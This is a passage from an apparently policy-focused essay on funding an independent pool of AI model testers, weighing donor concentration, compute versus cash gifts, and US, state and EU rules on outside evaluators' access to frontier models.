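If a foundation gives half the budget and 740 people share the rest equally, the effective number of donors is only about 4, because losing the foundation would halve the budget. If the foundation gives only 20% and about 1,190 people provide the rest, the effective number rises to nearly 25. A pool could reasonably refuse to take more than a fifth of its income from any one source, but it would grow more slowly and might have to turn down a grant that could have paid for its first engineer.

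This measure assumes that donors leave for separate reasons. They could also leave together, as Folding@home's volunteers did, so a pool with thousands of donors would still need reserves.

### Computing or cash

Large donors could give computing instead of money. *Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a non-profit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and give academics and other non-profits time on them. Researchers would apply through one simple process, and donors could earmark gifts for particular fields. The post also claims that buying the chips would slow AI development by leaving fewer for AI companies, but this seems doubtful because chip makers could produce more to meet the extra demand.

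One commenter asked why a charity should both run a data centre and judge grant applications, when researchers given cash could rent from any cloud company or spend the money on something they needed more. Another commenter suggested that chip time might be underpriced. If AI can soon automate valuable research, an hour on a chip could become much more expensive, and a charity that already owned chips would not have to pay the higher price. The proposal's author accepted that running a data centre probably involved too much overhead, and argued instead that a charity devoted to computing would be efficient to run and easy to explain to donors.

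Another objection was that donors would prefer to support their favourite research directly. The author answered that most major donors lack the time or expertise to find and vet projects. That is a good argument for a specialist grant-maker, but the grant-maker could just as well give money as compute.

The case for cash is even stronger for testing frontier models, because agent tests often cost far more in API charges than in chip time, and a pool can't use chip time to pay for replies from a closed model. To guard against rising prices, a pool could reserve rented chips a year at a time, which would fix the price without making the pool responsible for cooling and repairs.

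Donors can also earmark cash for computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 "compute budget" from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, followed by $22.7 million in general support in October. The compute grant would pay for the $356,000-a-year testing programme for about 20 months. A tester could divide such a grant between chips and API requests as each test required.

The CAIS cluster is a smaller, real version of Just Compute. If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, the cluster's 256 chips would cost about $3.4 million a year. CAIS also provides staff to help users, which many researchers may need as much as the chips. However, in September 2025 new outside applicants needed an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, so their access depended on that funder's approval.

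Public research computing has a similar barrier. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024. Researchers apply to it for time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. Such programmes suit a university group that plans a study months ahead better than a volunteer organisation that wants to test a model the week it comes out.

Donating compute makes the most sense when the donor already owns chips it isn't using. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so running one for an hour costs roughly $0.11 in electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. The pool would have to pay $2.50 to rent one for the same time. A university that lent an idle cluster over the summer could therefore make a valuable gift at little cost. A donor who would need to buy new chips would do better to give the pool the money.

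### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage serious risks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their framework. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The law includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that might eventually help outside testers, but it does not give those testers a right to test companies' models.

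Illinois goes further. As Charnock and colleagues note, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit need not involve testing a model.

Such an audit is only as useful as the framework it checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make violations hard to prove, so a company could pass even a strict audit of them.

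Federal law has no equivalent requirement, although companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. None of these measures would by itself pay for unaffiliated testers or give them access.

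A federal law could remove some existing duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticized an earlier draft bill, leaked from the company, for overriding so much state law, and thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Supporters of outside testing should therefore check what a bill would replace as well as what it would add.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to opening access. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with suitable access and enough time. For monitoring after release, a separate provision, Measure 3.5, requires companies to give outside evaluators access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. That would let a pool run tests that no ordinary account allows.

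However, the code does not create a fund for evaluators' staff, and companies can set criteria for who qualifies. A pool that applied would need a legal entity, named testers, secure storage and a record of competent work. It could build that record by testing open-weight models, which requires no one's permission, and use small donations to pay the people who prepare the application.
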